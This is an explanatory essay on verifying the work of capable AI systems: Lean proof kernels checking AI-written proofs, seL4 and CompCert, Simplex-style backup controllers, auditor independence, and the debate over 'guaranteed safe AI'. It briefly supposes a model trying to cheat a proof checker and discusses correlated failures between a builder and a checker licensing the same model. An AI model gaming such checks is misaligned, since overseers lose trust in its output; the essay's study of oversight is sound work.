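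Only the kernel has to be trustworthy. It is several thousand lines long, short enough for experts to read, and other people have written separate checkers to compare it with. A model that hallucinates, guesses or even tries to cheat can waste time, but a correct kernel will reject any false step.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, the proof is 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. The organisations behind Lean and its main library issued a joint statement on the proof's verification the next day, and an independent rerun through Lean's kernel followed three days later.

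Other results from the same year had less publicity. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) lists a Lean proof of the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, which an AI agent called Gauss completed. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists an economic theory library of almost a million lines of Lean, which one researcher produced with language models. By contrast, Thomas Hales and a team took from 2003 to 2014 to check a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres in three dimensions, and they wrote most of the formal steps by hand.

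So, contrary to the everyday belief, a more capable model produces a larger number of guaranteed results. A firm returning to a weaker model would get the same guarantee from the same proof checker's kernel, but for fewer and easier theorems.

A guarantee of this kind covers only the formal statement. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that a successful check establishes the encoded theorem relative to the kernel, the definitions, any imported results and the axioms. People still have to confirm that the encoded theorem is the one they wanted. Some systems make this easier. AxiomProver, which its developers describe in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026), puts the statement and the proof in separate files, so a mathematician needs to closely read only the statement file, which is shorter.

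*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) formalizes a result in quantum computing. Language models wrote every line of the Lean code. The human team then worked with an author of the original theorem to audit the final statement and every definition it relied on.

J. L. Nielsen raised a related objection, that some definitions in the Riemann proof are trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines this objection. A trivially true definition in the middle of a proof can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel still checks the whole path to the final statement. Such a definition matters only if the final statement uses it. Lean's main library states the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines, so a reader can check what it means without reading the other 17 million lines.

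### The cost of verifying software

Engineers can prove things about programs in the same way, but for decades the work took too much effort for most of them. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of code do exactly what the specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day per line, including nine person-years spent on tools that others could reuse. The proof also uncovered 144 defects that earlier testing had missed.

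AI models are making this work much faster. CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. Xavier Leroy reported in 2009 that writing and verifying it had taken about three person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI coding agents moved it into Lean in six weeks. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because they had a finished proof to follow and many of them worked in parallel. But the kernel checks their output as strictly as it would check Leroy's, so the speed doesn't weaken the guarantee.

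If verification keeps taking less work, firms will be able to verify ordinary software that nobody would have spent half a day per line on. They will still have to decide what the software should do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The seL4 proof also depended on the hardware and the compiler working correctly, so a faulty chip could still make the verified system fail.

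### A simple controller behind a complex one

When a system is too complicated to verify, engineers can back it up with one they have verified. Lui Sha described this arrangement, known as Simplex, in 2001. A complex controller normally runs the machine. Engineers have proved that a simple backup controller can keep the machine safe if it takes over under any of a known set of conditions. A monitor switches control to the backup just before the machine leaves that set.

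Braking is the easiest example. A car at speed v that takes t seconds to react and slows at a rate a needs a distance of

$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with half a second to react and braking at 5 metres per second squared, that is 50 metres. As long as the road ahead is clear for more than 50 metres, an AI driver can do whatever it likes. At 50 metres the brakes take over. If the engineer assumes a slippery road and halves the braking rate, the distance grows to 90 metres. The guarantee then covers worse weather, but the car has to slow down for obstacles that it could have dealt with later. This is a dial in the sense of the first section, and it leaves the AI driver as capable as before.

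The everyday belief is partly right here, because the dependable component is the simpler one. But it is dependable because of the proof, which its simplicity made feasible. Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup based on the well-tested control laws of the older 747. The plane can benefit from the older controller's record without flying the whole journey on it.

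Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that emergency systems have drawbacks. Automatic braking may react to a harmless object, and a sudden stop can cause a collision from behind. They suggest putting another AI system between the main system and the emergency one. The main system might classify an object in the road as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. The middle system, with a lower confidence in that classification, would change lanes early, so the emergency brakes would seldom be needed. The middle system doesn't have to be verified, because its only job is to keep the car out of situations where the emergency system would act.

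A fallback also has to be safe in the situation where it takes over. Pulling over was not a safe fallback for the Cruise taxi in San Francisco.

### Audit and inspection

Human institutions also use limited, rule-bound checkers to review the work of capable people. A building inspector can refuse to approve a tower they couldn't design, and an auditor can refuse to sign off on the accounts of a company they couldn't run. Checkers don't need the skill of the people they check, but they do need a narrower question to answer, access to the evidence, and a reason to answer honestly.

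That last condition often fails. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in which some plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors, and someone else occasionally repeated their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. Most of the improvement must have come from the new arrangement, because the auditors came from the same profession as before.

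Standards for checking software have long called for this kind of separation. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains that one widely used standard defines independence as technical, managerial and financial. Two firms can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model, in which case the checker may miss exactly the errors the builder makes. Ghanem proposes measuring this directly by planting errors from other sources in the work and comparing how often the checker misses those with how often it misses the builder's own. If it misses 10% of the planted errors and 30% of the builder's, the pair is failing together three times as often as independence would predict.

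Audits also rely on samples, which can easily miss rare fraud. Checking everything is expensive and may still leave a lot of fraud. Benjamin Olken (2007) studied road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages, where the chance of a government audit was normally about 4%. Raising it to 100% cut the share of spending that engineers couldn't account for by eight percentage points, which was less than a third of the unexplained spending. Villagers could still hide money in ways the auditors didn't look for, just as a program can fail in ways its specification doesn't mention.

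### Work with no cheap check

A mathematical proof is much easier to check than to find, but a lot of paid work is hard to check. To judge whether a legal strategy was the best one available, a second lawyer has to think through the case again, and a firm may not know for years whether it hired the right manager. A check can cover the parts with clear answers, such as whether the cases cited in a legal brief exist, but a brief that passes may still be unpersuasive.

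Tests of logical consistency are a partial substitute, because they don't require anyone to know the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is also consistent. The test can't distinguish it from a model that is right, so teaching a model to be consistent makes its errors harder to find.

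A proof about a physical system such as a car is really about a mathematical description of it, which somebody has to supply. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that when an AI system builds this description from camera images, nobody can guarantee its accuracy, because engineers can't fully explain how the system interprets an image and can test only a tiny share of the images it might see. They therefore prefer emergency systems that use a simple sensor such as radar. Floridi's design keeps the weakness it was meant to remove, because its proven brakes still rely on an unproven camera system.

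### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, want to extend proof from programs and brakes to powerful AI systems in general. Their paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a mathematical model of how the AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) had already made the stronger claim that provable safety is the only way to control AI that is more capable than people.

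Critics accept the mathematics but doubt that the model it relies on matches the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof guarantees something about symbols, and that nobody has a description of human bodies, societies or economies precise enough for the symbols to match the world. Nobody knows how to write "causes no serious harm" as a formula either. On this view, the word "guaranteed" is itself dangerous because it encourages people to worry less about everything the model leaves out.

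Supporters reply that the plan never required a perfect model. A model can include its own uncertainty and allow for every way the world might plausibly behave. The braking calculation doesn't require knowing how slippery the road is if it assumes the worst. Aircraft engineers already rely on imperfect models and get far better results than testing alone could have achieved. Supporters also expect AI to write models and proofs that would be too much work for people to write. This was speculative in 2024, but the proofs of 2026 have made the part about proofs much more believable.

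The other half, the models, is where the disagreement now lies. If a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most ε when the model is right, and the model is wrong in some way that matters with probability δ, then

$$P(\text{harm})\leq \varepsilon+\delta.$$

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the total is about 1%, and a proof a thousand times stronger would barely change it. Only a better or more cautious model would help, and a more cautious model rules out more of what an AI can do. A model that allows for anything people might do with a piece of advice would rule out almost everything an AI adviser could say.

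How much the plan can deliver therefore depends on whether anyone can measure δ. Engineers can largely do so for a braking system, by driving test cars on wet and dry roads and comparing the stopping distances with the formula. A laboratory could at least check whether a machine that copies DNA refuses to copy a fixed list of dangerous sequences. For an AI system that advises a government, the supporters have not yet shown how anyone would write the model, let alone test it. Until they do, the critics have the stronger case on this point.
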